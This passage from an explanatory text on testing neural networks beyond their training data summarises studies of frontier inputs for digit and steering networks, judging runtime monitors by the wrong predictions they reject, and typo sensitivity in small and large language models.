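The first term spreads the pairs along the frontier, and the second keeps the two members of each pair alike.

Riccio and Tonella used the inputs only for testing. They compared good and poor versions of two networks, a digit classifier and one that steers a simulated car at 15 miles per hour. The poor steering network was trained on a single winding road and the good one on a more varied set. They counted a failing digit as valid if a person identified it as the original digit, and a road as valid if its sharpest bend had a radius of at least 47 feet, the minimum for 15 miles per hour in American design guidelines.

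| Network | Failing inputs examined | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 99.1% accurate | 90 | 69 |
| Digit classifier, 84.3% accurate | 90 | 82 |
| Steering, varied training roads | 142 | 1 |
| Steering, one training road | 229 | 56 |

The better steering network almost passes, since it failed on only one valid road, whose radius exceeded the minimum by less than half a foot. The better digit classifier does not pass, because people could still read 77% of its failing digits. However, their average confidence in the digits they read correctly was only 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the poorer classifier's failing digits.

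Riccio and Tonella also measured the frontier's radius, which is the average distance of its inputs from a plain reference, such as a digit in a computer typeface or a straight road. For the failing digits, the radius was 10.60 for the better classifier and 10.33 for the poorer one. The difference was consistent over ten runs but was less than 3%, probably because much of the distance comes from the ordinary difference between handwriting and the typeface. For the failing roads, the radii were 57.2 and 55.6, a difference that could be due to chance. People comparing digits from the two frontiers saw a much clearer difference. Both judges found the poorer network's digit easier to read in 77 comparisons and the better network's in 4, and they disagreed in 19.

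The same search could test abstention if the engineer redefined a failure as a switch from answering to abstaining. Each pair would then contain one image that the network answers and a similar one on which it abstains. Showing these pairs to people would reveal whether the network stops answering at about the point where the digit becomes unreadable. If it keeps answering beyond that point, it is overconfident, and if it stops much earlier, it is needlessly cautious.

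### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

A monitor is a component that rejects some of a network's predictions while the system is running. Researchers often test a monitor by how well it separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, using metrics such as AUROC and FPR95. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should instead be judged by the wrong predictions it rejects, whether or not the inputs are OOD.

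The two standards differ when the network correctly classifies an unfamiliar input, such as a brightened photograph. Rejecting that input makes the system less useful. They also differ when the network misclassifies an ordinary input, an error that a monitor looking only for anomalies will miss. They agree on an image that belongs to no known class, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

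Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters by pairing each of three normal datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with nine sets of OOD inputs. Three sets contained new classes, three contained images with altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three contained adversarial images. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios.

They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each image. Even on the sets with new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on normal images. It missed a larger share on the altered and adversarial sets, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

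The share of a classifier's errors that an OOD detector stops depends on how common anomalies are. Suppose a classifier that is 95% accurate on normal images is tested on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images of new classes. It makes 1,050 errors, and a perfect OOD detector stops 1,000 of them, or 95%. With only 10 new-class images and the same 1,000 normal ones, the classifier makes 60 errors and the detector stops 10, or 17%. A test set that is half anomalies can therefore make a monitor look far more useful than it would be where anomalies are rare.

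Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the two standards lead to different rankings. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside the boxes. It caught the largest share of errors, but this advantage did not appear in the comparison based on OOD inputs.

They also suggest leaving out misclassified training images when fitting a monitor, because a single misplaced image can greatly stretch a box. For Outside-the-Box, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. The share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%, with a slight but statistically significant decrease.

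In the worked example, their standard would also count failures that the anomaly rate leaves out. If 8 of the 110 confident answers on normal images were wrong, a monitor that accepts every answer with confidence above 0.9 would have let through 18 wrong predictions instead of 10.

Counting only wrong predictions also misses inputs that the network gets right by luck. A steering network may predict the right angle on one frame of a snowy road, but the engineer may still want it to hand over control before the next frame. The requirement for inputs outside the operating conditions can therefore be to hand over control whether or not the prediction is correct.

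### Why language models are harder to test

An engineer who tests a CIFAR-10 classifier knows its ten classes and can inspect all 50,000 training images. A large language model's training text is so large and varied that nobody can easily say what lies outside it. A misspelt sentence, an obscure dialect or a strange combination of topics may all have appeared in it. Without knowing that an input is OOD, a tester can't say how far it is from the training data or interpret the model's response.

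Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoid this problem by training their own small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expect these stories to contain no typos. The model has 25 million parameters and reads one character at a time. Most language models read longer chunks of text, and a typo can change how a word divides into chunks, which would mix the effect of the typo with the effect of the new division.

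They then added typos to a chosen percentage of the words. They changed each affected word once, without altering its length, by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing capitals. The percentage provides the scale of distance that is missing for large models. The scale is imperfect because swapping two letters can turn "from" into "form", which is also a word in the model's training data.

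Suresh and colleagues measured the response inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activations of one layer as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is a surrogate for the model's internal activations on normal text, so text unlike the training data should need more features or produce a larger reconstruction error. The number of active features rose almost linearly with the percentage of typos and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo.

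A score combining unusual features and reconstruction error averaged 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. It also rose when the style changed, averaging 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare. The scores measure how unusual the text is to the model, not whether the model's output became worse or more cautious. Training on the typo examples with high scores taught the model to cope with typos better than training on those with the lowest scores.

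For larger models, Suresh and colleagues measured performance directly by adding typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in just 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% with typos in 5% of the words, and to 68.8% with typos in 75%. More than half of its decline therefore occurred at the lowest typo rate, which testing only at high rates would not have shown.

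These results show that the larger models are sensitive to typos, but not that typos are OOD for them. Suresh and colleagues say that Llama was probably trained on many typos. Its scores for stories with and without typos also overlapped more than the small model's did. A model should abstain on an image of no known class, but it should still answer a question with a misspelt word, because the misspelling usually doesn't change the answer.
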